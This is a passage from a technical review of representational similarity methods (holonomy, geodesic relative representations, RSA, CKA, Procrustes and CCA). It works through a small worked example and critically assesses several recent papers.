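A second test compared recurrent networks with state-space models, whose internal dynamics are linear within each block. The task was to remember two angles during a delay. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino treated time as an additional input coordinate, so G also described how the activations changed over time. Under RSA, a trained recurrent network was equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models, whereas MSA separated the models by both architecture and training.

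MSA requires more information than RSA or CKA, which need only activations for a list of inputs. To compute derivatives, the analyst must have the network itself or fit a model to recorded activity. The analyst must also know which variations of the input to average over. For images, this usually means choosing a low-dimensional slice, such as the blends between a few examples.

### Rotation around a loop

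G describes a representation at one input at a time, whereas *holonomy* is the rotation an arrow accumulates as you carry it around a loop without turning it relative to the surface. For example, if you carry an arrow this way over a globe from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, it returns rotated by 90 degrees. On a flat sheet, it would return unchanged.

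Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, apply this idea to a layer's activations:

1. Record the activations for a pool of about 2,000 inputs and whiten them.
2. Choose a small loop of inputs around one image, such as 12 points on a circle.
3. For each step along the loop, find the k activations in the pool that are nearest to the midpoint of the step, and subtract their weighted mean.
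4. Find the rotation that best aligns this cloud of neighbours at the start of the step with the cloud at the end, using only the q directions in which they vary most.
5. Multiply the rotations together to get a matrix H, and report ‖H − I‖/(2√p), where p is the number of units and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The score is 0 if nothing has rotated and 1 if every direction has reversed. A 90-degree turn in a plane scores 0.71. Whitening and using only rotations make the score invariant to any invertible linear map.

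However, step 4 of the preprint's algorithm has a serious problem. It uses the same neighbours and the same mean for both ends of a step, so the two clouds are identical and the best rotation between them is the identity. The preprint's proof that linear layers score 0 relies only on the clouds being identical, so it also applies to nonlinear layers. In exact arithmetic, any network whose clouds vary in all q directions would score 0.

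Most of the reported scores are a few ten-millionths, about the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. On handwritten digits, a loop of radius zero, where the input never moves, scored 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, while real loops with radii up to 0.02 scored about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Scores this small are not evidence of rotation, although Sevetlidis and Pavlidis cite a nonzero score alongside a CKA of 0.987 as evidence that holonomy detects differences that CKA misses. Using separate neighbours for the two ends raised the score to 0.22, which they attribute to noise from mismatched neighbours.

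A result that is harder to dismiss comes from moving a digit around a small loop of positions. A convolutional network whose padding and pooling disrupt such shifts scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, while a network that largely preserves them scored 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Even this gap might come from rounding errors, which have more effect when a cloud barely varies in some directions.

To test whether holonomy predicts robustness, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with four recipes and five random seeds each. Across the 20 networks, the holonomy score correlated at about 0.81 with accuracy under two kinds of adversarial attack, which make small changes to an image to cause errors, and at −0.79 with accuracy on blurred or noisy images. After controlling for accuracy on clean images, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.28 for the attacks and 0.03 for the corrupted images, and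 none was statistically significant.

One of the recipes also looks faulty. Attacks should lower accuracy, but the networks trained to resist them classified 68% of attacked images correctly and only 12% of clean ones, where guessing would give 10%.

The heaviest computation is a matrix decomposition at each step of the loop, which takes time proportional to k × p × q. Randomly projecting wide layers down to 1,024 dimensions reduced the reported computation by a factor of 31 to 75. But projection discards information, so invariance to all invertible linear maps is no longer guaranteed. The main experiments also standardised each unit separately instead of whitening. Standardising removes the effect of rescaling individual units, but the result still depends on the choice of axes.

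### Distances to anchors along a curved surface

G changes under a stretch because it measures movement in the activations, whose coordinates are arbitrary. One can instead measure how far the network's output moves. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) uses this to modify relative representations, which describe each input by its cosine similarity to a set of anchors. It replaces the cosine with an approximation to the *geodesic* distance, the length of the shortest path along a curved surface.

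The metric is again a table of derivatives multiplied by its transpose, but this table holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. If the activations are stretched and the next layer undoes the stretch, the output changes exactly as before. In the four-point example, with a and b as anchors, the distances from input c measured through the readout are 4 to a and 3 to b in both the square and the stretched copy.

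With a linear readout like this one, the distances are differences between outputs, so they contain no information about the representation beyond what is in the outputs. With a nonlinear decoder, the output can follow a curved path between two points, and the length of that path also depends on the layer's geometry.

Finding the shortest path is slow. Yu and colleagues therefore take the straight line between an input's activations and an anchor's, divide it into steps, run the decoder at each step and add up the distances between successive outputs. As the steps get smaller, the total approaches the length of the output's path, which can't be shorter than the geodesic. With eight steps, the straight-line and geodesic methods ranked pairs of images almost identically in tests on 100 images from each of two datasets. The straight-line method runs the decoder once per step for every anchor.

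The experiments tested the method on four pretrained image models. The retrieval test measured how well each image's list of distances in one model could be matched with the same image's list in another. Each image scores 1 if its correct match ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, and the average of these scores is called the mean reciprocal rank. The stitching test measured how well a classifier trained on one model's lists worked on another's. The geodesic distances used either a decoder trained to predict the image's class or one trained to identify the individual image.

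| Dataset | Retrieval, cosine | Retrieval, class decoder | Retrieval, image decoder | Stitching accuracy, cosine | Stitching accuracy, class decoder | Stitching accuracy, image decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.387 | 90.7% | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.445 | 77.5% | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.221 | 0.412 | 0.566 | 54.9% | 50.1% | 47.9% |
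| CUB (birds) | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.523 | 53.1% | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.314 | 38.4% | 59.0% | 41.6% |

The choice of decoder determines which differences the distances preserve. A class decoder need not separate two images of the same class, which helps with classification but makes it hard to find one particular image among thousands in ten classes. The image decoder gave the best retrieval on every dataset, but plain cosines gave the best stitching on ImageNet. The geodesic methods had the advantage of a decoder trained for the purpose, which the cosines did not use.

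The stitching averages include each model paired with itself. Between different models, accuracy on the bird images was about 47% with cosines and 54% with the class decoder. Yu and colleagues warn that the straight-line approximation can fail where the surface curves sharply, which usually happens far from the training data.

### Straightening in language models

Text changes one token at a time, so an analyst can't take a derivative with respect to the text, but can measure how sharply a layer's activations turn from one token to the next. If xₖ is the residual stream at token k in a given layer, the kth step is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the *curvature* of a passage is the average angle between successive steps. Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling leave this angle unchanged, but non-uniform stretching can change it. For example, the path from a to b to c turns by 90 degrees in the square and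 by 37 degrees in the stretched copy.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how much curvature falls between the first layer and later ones, and called this drop straightening. A straighter path might make the next token easier to predict, because the next state would lie close to a continuation of the last step. In the language model Gemma-2-27B, the paths for natural text were straightest in the middle layers, and shuffling the tokens reduced the straightening.

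One experiment tested whether straightening increases as the model infers the structure of its context. Each square of a 6 by 6 grid stood for a different common word, and the model received a random walk over the grid as a sequence of words, without being told about the grid. With up to 1,024 tokens of context, it learned to give higher scores to words on neighbouring squares. Its representations of new five-word walks also followed straighter paths late in the context than early on, by 0.75 standard deviations. Whether the same walk had already appeared in the context made almost no difference, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation.

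In a harder version, each square of a 4 by 4 grid stood for four related words, and the model saw one of the four at random. Some pairs of words from neighbouring squares never appeared together in the context. The model still predicted these transitions, and their paths were 0.6 standard deviations straighter than those early in the context.

Across five context lengths in the first grid, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores for neighbouring words. This is weak evidence of a specific link, because it rests on only five averages that all rise with context. All the comparisons were within one model, so differences in coordinates between networks can't explain the results, but the size of the angles still depends on how that model scales each direction.

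The pattern did not hold for every task the model learned from context. When Hosseini and colleagues gave it examples of countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answer did not. In a set of riddles, the path through the answer was one standard deviation less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for applying a rule. They did not alter the curvature directly, so it is unknown whether straighter paths help the model predict or are only a by-product of learning the grid.

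## How RSA and CKA compare two models

RSA and CKA both score how well two models' n by n tables agree. RSA uses tables of distances, while CKA uses Gram matrices or nonlinear versions of them. The two methods can give very different scores for the same pair of networks, as the four-point example shows.

### Correlating two tables of distances

Neuroscientists developed RSA to test computational models against brain recordings. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) explained that a model's units have no known correspondence to the channels of a recording, such as the voxels (small blocks of tissue) in a functional MRI scan. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two recording methods. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed comparing dissimilarity matrices instead, and demonstrated the method by relating fMRI scans of people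 viewing objects to a range of computational models. The idea of comparing the relations among items instead of the items themselves goes back at least to work by the psychologists Shepard and Chipman in 1970.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose n inputs and record how each system responds to each of them.
2. Choose a measure of distance between two responses.
3. Fill in an RDM for each system. The table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so it holds n(n − 1)/2 separate distances.
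4. List the distances above the diagonal in the same order for both systems, and correlate the two lists.

In the four-point example, the square's six distances are 1.41 for each side and 2 for each diagonal. In the stretched copy, they are 3.16 for each side, 6 for a–c and 2 for b–d. The Pearson correlation uses each distance minus its list's mean. These differences are −0.20 for each side of the square and 0.39 for each diagonal. In the stretched copy, they are −0.28 for each side, 2.56 for a–c and −1.44 for b–d. The products of matching differences add up to 0.65, and dividing by the product of the two lists' vector lengths (0.68 and 2.99) gives a correlation of 0.32.

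Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of distances. In the square, the sides share rank 2.5 and the diagonals share rank 5.5. In the stretched copy, b–d has rank 1, the sides share rank 3.5 and a–c has rank 6. One diagonal now ranks as far above the sides as the other ranks below them, so their contributions cancel and the correlation is 0. By this version of RSA, the two networks' geometries are unrelated, even though both networks compute the same function.

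In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) compared 37 pretrained vision and language models with fMRI scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes. They built an RDM for each of 180 brain regions per hemisphere and for each layer of each model, and took the Pearson correlation of the best-matching layer. Vision models matched the early visual areas and a region that responds to the layout of scenes. Language models matched a region that responds to people and animals, on the side of the brain, and did so better than the vision models. The language models received captions rather than images, so their match with that region may partly reflect what caption writers choose to mention. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla acknowledge the mismatch in inputs.

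### What each choice in RSA changes

The inputs determine which differences between two systems can affect the score. If the analyst drops d from the four-point example, the remaining distances are 1.41, 1.41 and 2 in the square and 3.16, 3.16 and 6 in the stretched copy, and their Pearson correlation is 1. If the analyst drops c instead, the square's distances are the same, but the stretched copy's are 3.16, 3.16 and 2, and the correlation is −1. Three distances are far too few for a real analysis, but a larger set of inputs can have the same problem if it covers some kinds of variation and misses others.

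The choice of distance determines which coordinate changes RSA ignores. With Euclidean distance, it ignores rotations, shifts and uniform scaling. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes correlation distance as another popular choice. This distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two responses across units. It removes each response's average activation, which is useful if the analyst has studied overall activity separately. But the average over units depends on the axes, so a rotation can change the correlation distance. In the square, inputs a and d, at (1,0) and (0,−1), have a correlation distance of 0, because in both responses the first unit is more active than the second by the same amount. After a rotation of 45 degrees, a has equal activation in both units, and its correlation with any other input is undefined. An RDM of correlation distances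 is therefore a fingerprint under permutations of the units but not under rotations.

The last choice is how to compare the two lists. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) recommends basing this choice on what the model is meant to predict. If the model predicts only which distances are larger, a rank correlation is appropriate. Rank correlation also suits comparisons between very different kinds of measurement. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses Spearman correlation to relate fMRI, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of a convolutional network. If the model also predicts the relative sizes of the gaps between distances, Pearson correlation is appropriate. If it predicts the ratios of the distances, which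 requires a meaningful zero, the analyst can use the cosine between the two lists, which does not subtract their means.

These choices have a large effect on the score for the four-point example:

| Comparison of the square and the stretched copy | Score |
|---|---|
| RSA, cosine of Euclidean distances | 0.95 |
| RSA, cosine of squared distances | 0.84 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation of squared distances | 0.45 |
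| RSA, Pearson correlation of Euclidean distances | 0.32 |
| RSA, Spearman correlation of either | 0 |

Noise in brain data makes two responses look farther apart than they are. If the noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, a correlation removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated noise that adds different amounts to different distances. Their data contained only noise, with a small correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, and they compared the data with two models that grouped four conditions into different pairs. RSA with Pearson correlation favoured the same model in about 77% of simulations, although neither model was correct.

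Their remedy, crossvalidated distances, requires repeated measurements. The analyst multiplies the difference between two responses in one repeat by the same difference in another, so that independent errors cancel on average. With these distances, each model was chosen half the time in the simulations, but the estimates vary more, especially with only two repeats. An artificial network usually gives the same activations for the same input, so the analyst can use ordinary distances.

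### From Gram matrices to CKA

CKA starts from inner products. Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. Multiplying the matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adding up the products gives

sum of (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The left-hand side compares the networks input by input, and the right-hand side compares them unit by unit. Each entry of YᵀX is n − 1 times the covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other. Two Gram matrices therefore agree strongly when many units in one network vary together with units in the other, and the analyst never has to decide which units correspond.

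Dividing by (n − 1)² gives the linear form of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. The general form replaces the inner product with a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs' representations. If K and L are the two tables of kernel values, then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

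Here H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. Multiplying a table by H on both sides makes every row and column add up to zero. For a table of inner products, this is equivalent to subtracting each unit's mean before computing the inner products.

HSIC grows if either network's activations get larger. CKA removes this dependence in the same way that a correlation coefficient normalises a covariance:

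CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and it lies between 0 and 1. With inner products, it is called linear CKA, and statisticians have known it since the 1970s as the RV coefficient. Linear CKA is invariant to rotations, shifts and uniform scaling. (Debiased versions of CKA correct the error that comes from using few inputs.)

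The columns of the four-point example already have a mean of zero, so the Gram matrices need no centring:

| | Square | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of a with itself, and of c with itself | 1 | 9 |
| Inner product of a and c | −1 | −9 |
| Inner product of b with itself, and of d with itself | 1 | 1 |
| Inner product of b and d | −1 | −1 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

Inputs a and c account for four entries in each matrix, and the products of matching entries add up to 4 × 9 = 36. Inputs b and d add another 4, for a total of 40. The squared entries add up to 8 for the square and 4 × 81 + 4 = 328 for the stretched copy. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel, so linear CKA is 40/√(8 × 328) ≈ 0.78.

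### When RSA and CKA coincide

Much of the gap between 0.78 and 0.32 comes from how each method subtracts averages. Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that RSA is identical to linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the whole table with H and compares the results by cosine.

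The squared distance between inputs i and j is Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the Gram matrix. The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column, so multiplying by the centring matrix H on both sides removes them and leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor of −2 appears for both networks and cancels in the cosine, so centred squared distances and centred Gram matrices give the same similarity.

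For example, the squared distance between a and c in the stretched copy is 36. Row a and column c each have a mean of 14, and the whole table has a mean of 10, so the centred entry is 36 − 14 − 14 + 10 = 18. This equals −2 times −9, the inner product of a and c.

Pearson correlation also subtracts a mean, but it uses the same overall mean for every distance and leaves out the zeros on the diagonal. This is why the Pearson correlation of the squared distances is 0.45, not 0.78. Subtracting row and column means also takes account of how far each input is from the centre of the data.

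Without centring, RSA with a cosine has a minimum score well above zero. Williams (2025) proves this in a shorter version of the work, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, by showing that the cosine between squared distances cannot fall below ⅓ for three inputs in a plane. For example, one network might place the inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another might place them at 1, 1 and −2. These positions are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. But the squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and their cosine is exactly ⅓.

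Diedrichsen and colleagues had already derived linear CKA from RSA in a different way. Two distances that share an input also share that input's measurement error. If all the true distances are zero and the noise is independent and equally large for every input, the estimates of two such distances have a correlation of 0.25. Treating the distances as independent therefore gives too much weight to patterns that noise easily produces. Diedrichsen and colleagues correct for this by using the covariance of the errors to whiten each model's list of squared distances. With ordinary distances and this noise, the cosine between two models' whitened lists equals linear CKA.

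In simulations based on three fMRI experiments, whitened RSA identified the correct model more often than plain RSA, and in further tests its advantage grew with the number of conditions. This is a good reason to prefer whitened RSA for noisy recordings. The algebra is the same for artificial networks, but their activations have no measurement noise, so the reason is weaker there.

The whitened cosine is also harder to interpret than a correlation. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that it is often close to 1 even for poor models, and they suggest comparing it with the score of a null model in which all inputs are equally far apart. The linear CKA between this null model and any representation is √(PR/(n − 1)), where PR is the representation's participation ratio. For the square, this is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, which is higher than the stretched copy's score, even though the stretched copy computes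 the same function as the square and the null model contains no information about which inputs are alike.

### Narrow and wide kernels

The most common nonlinear kernel is the radial basis function, or RBF:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

The RBF kernel used in CKA equals 1 when two inputs have the same representation and falls towards 0 as their representations move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fixed fraction of the median distance between representations in each network, so that uniform scaling does not affect the CKA score.

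With a narrow kernel, only pairs of nearby inputs have similarities much above 0, so CKA measures whether the same inputs are near each other in both networks. Distances between far-apart inputs have almost no effect. If the kernel is so narrow that every input is similar only to itself, both similarity tables become the identity matrix and CKA is 1, whatever the networks have learned.

With a wide kernel, every distance is small compared with σ, so k is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves the centred squared distances, so the score approaches linear CKA.

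The four-point example shows both limits. The median distance is 1.41 in the square and 3.16 in the stretched copy.

| σ as a fraction of the median distance | CKA, square and stretched copy |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| linear CKA | 0.78 |

The four inputs are too few to have neighbours within the range of a narrow kernel, so the near-perfect scores at the top of the table are not evidence of similarity. The same bandwidth could usefully compare local structure if there were thousands of inputs.

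RBF kernels also connect CKA to the transformed distances of Lin and Kriegeskorte, which level off beyond an upper threshold. Williams notes that CKA with an RBF kernel equals centred RSA on 2 − 2k, where k is the kernel value. This quantity rises with distance and levels off at 2. The curve is smooth and has no lower threshold, but it too preserves differences among short distances and shrinks those among long ones.

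### Why the largest components dominate CKA

The Gram matrix of a centred representation has one eigenvalue for each principal component, proportional to the variance along that component. Its eigenvectors give the positions of the n inputs along the components, scaled to length 1. If the first network has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors uᵢ, and the second has μⱼ and vⱼ, Kornblith and colleagues show that

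linear CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²),

where the sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of components. The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is 1 if two components arrange the inputs in the same way and 0 if their arrangements are uncorrelated. CKA weights each such match by the product of the two eigenvalues. CCA uses the same squared inner products but gives them all equal weight.

In the four-point example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 2 for the square and 18 and 2 for the stretched copy. The horizontal axis contributes 2 × 18 = 36 to the CKA numerator, and the vertical axis contributes 2 × 2 = 4. CCA gives the maximum score of 1 because the stretch does not change the relative positions of the inputs along either axis. Even if the stretch grew without limit, CKA would fall only to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, since the dominant axis would still match half of the square's variance.

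The weighting matters much more when one component is far larger than the rest. Suppose each of two networks has one component with eigenvalue 100 and 99 components with eigenvalue 1. If they agree on the large component and their small ones are all unrelated, CKA is 100²/(100² + 99) ≈ 0.99, even though the large component accounts for only about half of each network's total variance. If they agree on all 99 small components but not on the large one, CKA is about 0.01. Two networks can therefore score high while disagreeing completely about most of the directions in a layer. A single extreme input can create a component large enough to determine most of the score.

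Kornblith and colleagues regard the weighting as an advantage, because separately trained networks share their large components. They checked this by applying one network's Gram matrix to the eigenvectors of another's. The two matrices acted similarly on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and differently on the rest. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This supports their view for image classifiers, where the class labels lead all the networks to learn the same large components. It does not show what an analyst should do when studying a feature with little variance.

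### Matching layers across ten networks

In 2019, researchers had several ways to compare representations but no agreed way to choose between them. Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing each method on networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. A good method should find that each layer in one network is most similar to the same layer in another. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each method picked the corresponding layer, leaving out the output layer.

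| Index | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (CCA on the leading principal components) | 9.9% or 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA | 1.4% or 10.6% |

The two figures for CCA and SVCCA come from averaging the canonical correlations or their squares. Random guessing finds the right layer about one time in ten, so most of the CCA variants did little better than guessing, and one did much worse. CKA is HSIC with normalisation added, which raised the accuracy from 22% to 99%. Without normalisation, layers with large activations can score highly whether or not they correspond.

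The result helped make CKA a standard tool in deep learning. Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to study a network they had made eight times as deep by repeating its layers. More than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. As an independent check, they trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In this case, high CKA similarity did correspond to layers that added nothing useful for the task.

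However, the matching test only checks whether an index ranks the right layer first. It does not show whether a particular score, such as a CKA of 0.8, is high or low. To pass, an index only has to measure larger differences between layers than between random seeds, which is easier when layers vary in width and resolution, as they do in many convolutional networks.

CKA's lead was much smaller on transformers, where every layer has the same width. Kornblith and colleagues compared the 12 sublayers of transformer encoders trained from different initializations. All the indexes did better than chance, and RBF CKA and the version of CCA that averages squared correlations did slightly better than the rest. However, they noted that CCA misses a difference in feature scale between the attention and feed-forward sublayers.

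## Comparing by alignment, correlation and shared neighbours

RSA and CKA avoid matching units by comparing tables with one row and one column per input. Other methods work directly on the two representation matrices and find the rotation, linear recombination or regression that brings them closest together. A third group compares only each input's nearest neighbours, or the distances at which inputs join into clusters. On the four-point example, the scores range from a perfect match to a clear mismatch, mostly because the methods ignore different coordinate changes.

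### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after the best possible rotation or reflection. Let X and Y be two representation matrices for the same inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. If one layer is narrower, the analyst can add columns of zeros to it. The distance is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all matrices Q with QQᵀ = I. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

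so only the last term depends on Q. A singular value decomposition finds the Q that makes the trace as large as possible. It writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, none of them negative. The best choice is Q = UVᵀ, which makes the trace equal to the sum of the singular values. Therefore

distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

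For the square and the stretched copy, XᵀY is diagonal with entries 6 and 2, so the two figures are already aligned as well as possible. The squared norms are 4 and 20, and the distance is √(4 + 20 − 16) ≈ 2.83. Dividing each matrix by its norm removes the part of this distance that comes from size and gives a normalised similarity of (6 + 2)/√(4 × 20) ≈ 0.89.

Linear CKA gives the same pair 0.78. Its numerator adds the squares of the singular values, while Procrustes adds the singular values themselves, so large components dominate Procrustes less. In the earlier example of networks with one large component and 99 small ones, CKA was 0.99 when only the large component matched and 0.01 when only the small ones did. The normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.50 in both cases, because the large component and the 99 small ones each hold about half the variance. A single weak direction still has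 almost no effect on either score.

### Choosing which alignments to allow

An analyst can also restrict Q to a smaller set of rotations and reflections. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) proved in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the result is still a proper distance if the set is a group, meaning it contains the identity, the inverse of each member and the product of any two members. Aligning X to Y then gives the same distance as aligning Y to X.

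The strictest version they describe allows only permutations, so each unit must match exactly one unit in the other network. If a network rotated the square by 45 degrees, its Procrustes distance from the original would be 0, but its permutation distance would be 1.53. This version suits an analyst who thinks individual units are meaningful.

To ignore more than rotations, Williams and colleagues first whiten the data partially, by multiplying X by

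αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2).

This changes nothing at α = 1 and whitens the data completely at α = 0. With complete whitening, the similarity after normalising and rotating becomes the average canonical correlation, which stays the same under any invertible linear map. For the square and the stretched copy, the similarity rises from 0.89 at α = 1 to 0.94 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 0.

Convolutional layers need a different restriction. Their activations form a grid of image positions with several channels at each position, and analysts often flatten the grid into one long row per image. A rotation can then mix positions, so scrambling one network's positions in the same way for every image would not change the distance. Williams and colleagues rotate only the channels and keep the positions fixed, which takes much less computation and needs fewer images. With flattened activations, the distance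 was still rising with the number of images when they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, because a more flexible alignment can fit more of the accidental structure in a small sample.

### Why clustering needs the triangle inequality

Researchers who sort many networks into families need distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from network A to network C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Without it, two networks can both be close to a third but far from each other, and a clustering algorithm may put all three in one group.

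Subtracting a similarity from 1 is a common way to get a distance, but the result can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose we make a "tall copy" of the square by stretching the vertical axis by 3 instead of the horizontal one.

| Pair | Normalised Procrustes similarity, s | 1 − s | arccos s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and stretched copy | 0.89 | 0.11 | 26.6° |
| Square and tall copy | 0.89 | 0.11 | 26.6° |
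| Stretched copy and tall copy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 53.1° |

The two distances through the square add up to 0.21, which is less than the direct distance of 0.40. Williams and colleagues use the angle arccos s, which always satisfies the triangle inequality. Here the two short angles add up exactly to the long one, so the square lies on the shortest path between the two copies. Taking the arccosine also turns CKA and the average canonical correlation into proper distances.

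To find out how often the triangle inequality is violated in practice, Williams and colleagues compared the responses of 48 mouse brain regions to a film. Of the 1,128 pairs, 17 violated the inequality with 1 − s, and 14 did with RSA based on Spearman correlation. Among 2,000 image classifiers, about 10% of the sampled pairs violated it in the first layer. Using the angle instead of 1 − s also changed the hierarchical clustering of the brain regions. The two trees were about 85% similar, but this doesn't show which is more accurate. Ranking pairs of networks by similarity needs no correction, because the arccosine preserves the ranking.

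### A network's layers as a path

A proper distance can also measure how far each layer of a single network moves the representation. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) treats each layer's whole representation as one point and the network as a path from the input images to the correct labels. The paper mostly uses the arccosine of CKA as the distance, and repeats some analyses with the Procrustes angle.

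Three measurements describe the path. The length of a step is the distance between the representations before and after a block of layers, so the step has length zero if the block only rotates or uniformly scales its input. The interior angle at a layer is the angle between the directions to the previous layer and the next one. It is 180 degrees if the path is straight, as it would be at the square if three successive layers held the tall copy, the square and the stretched copy. Lange and colleagues also split each step into progress along the shortest route to the labels and deviation from that route.

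They trained two families of convolutional networks, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per architecture, and measured each path on 1,000 test images. As they expected, deeper networks had shorter steps on average, although even the deepest had a few long ones. Wider ResNets made more progress towards the labels and deviated less.

They had also expected training to straighten the paths, but most interior angles in the trained networks were just above 90 degrees, and training made the turns sharper in shallow and wide networks. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so angles near 90 degrees are not surprising, but this doesn't explain why training sharpened the turns.

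Lange and colleagues suggest that the networks may be inefficient, that their architecture may block the direct route, or that these distances may not be the natural ones. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because stretching one axis counts as a step under both distances, even though a following linear layer could undo the stretch exactly.

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA removes the effect of such stretches. It finds the weighted sum of units in one network and the weighted sum of units in the other that are most correlated across inputs. It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until the narrower layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average of these canonical correlations or of their squares.

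In the four-point example both canonical correlations are 1, which is correct if every invertible linear map counts as a change of coordinates. But CCA gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones, and a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues shows that it fails on layers with as many units as inputs.

Two variants try to reduce the influence of weak directions. SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps just enough of each representation's top principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and then averages the canonical correlations between the two sets. In the stretched copy, the horizontal axis has only 90% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both axes and the score is still 1.

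The cutoff can cause abrupt changes in the score, however. If one network stretches the square horizontally by a factor of 9.9 and another stretches it vertically by the same factor, each long axis holds just under 99% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both axes of each network and gives a score of 1. If both factors increase to 10, SVCCA keeps only the long axis of each network. Those two axes are uncorrelated, so the score falls to 0.

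Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, has no cutoff. Morcos and colleagues (2018) instead weight each canonical correlation by how strongly its weighted sum is related to the original units. As Klabunde and colleagues set out, the weight of the ith correlation is proportional to

|⟨Xwᵢ, x₁⟩| + |⟨Xwᵢ, x₂⟩| + …,

where Xwᵢ is the weighted sum and x₁, x₂ and so on are the columns of X. The weights depend on X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Rotating X can change it too, because the formula adds absolute values unit by unit. In the four-point example the weights make no difference, since both correlations are 1.

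### Linear regression

Regression asks how well a linear map can predict one representation from the other. With the column means subtracted, the score for predicting Y from X is

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices W. Any invertible linear map of the predictor X leaves the score unchanged, because W can absorb it. The same change to the target Y alters how much each direction contributes to the error, so the score ignores only rotations and uniform scaling of Y.

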